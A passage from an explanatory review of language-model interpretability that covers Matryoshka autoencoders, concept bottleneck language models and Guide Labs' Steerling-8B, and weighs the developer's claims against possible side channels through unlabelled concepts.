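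Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but their inner groups merge more features because they have few latents. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups less weight in training, which improved several measures of separation. On the test with profession and gender, however, greater weight worked better, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

### Language models with a concept bottleneck

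Some developers build named concepts into the language model instead of searching for them afterwards. Labelling is a major obstacle, because labelling 500,000 texts for 100 concepts would take 50 million labels. Earlier text bottleneck models fitted a linear classifier to concept labels written by GPT-4. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports a method that works on classification datasets of this size without labels from GPT-4, and compares it with other interpretable language models on accuracy, efficiency and interpretability.

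The company Guide Labs has built a larger model that generates text. Its paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can understand. According to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, a report on the company's funding, a system called Atlas labelled the training data with these concepts. If Atlas makes regular mistakes, a concept's name may not match what the model learned, as happened with machine-labelled image concepts.

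Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can suppress or amplify a concept without retraining. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that capability and interpretability both improve as such models grow. These are the developer's claims about its own product.

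A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suspects that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions. Showing that suppressing a concept reliably changes the output would largely address this concern. But that test corresponds only to the cause score in RAVEL. A user who suppresses "France" also needs to know whether the model still writes correctly about the French language.

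Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model also learned thousands of concepts without specific training, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The company presents this as a strength, and it may well be useful. But if predictions can pass through these unlabelled concepts as a side channel, the labelled ones might explain only a small part of the output. One could test this by keeping the labelled concepts fixed, changing the unlabelled ones and measuring how much the model's predictions change.
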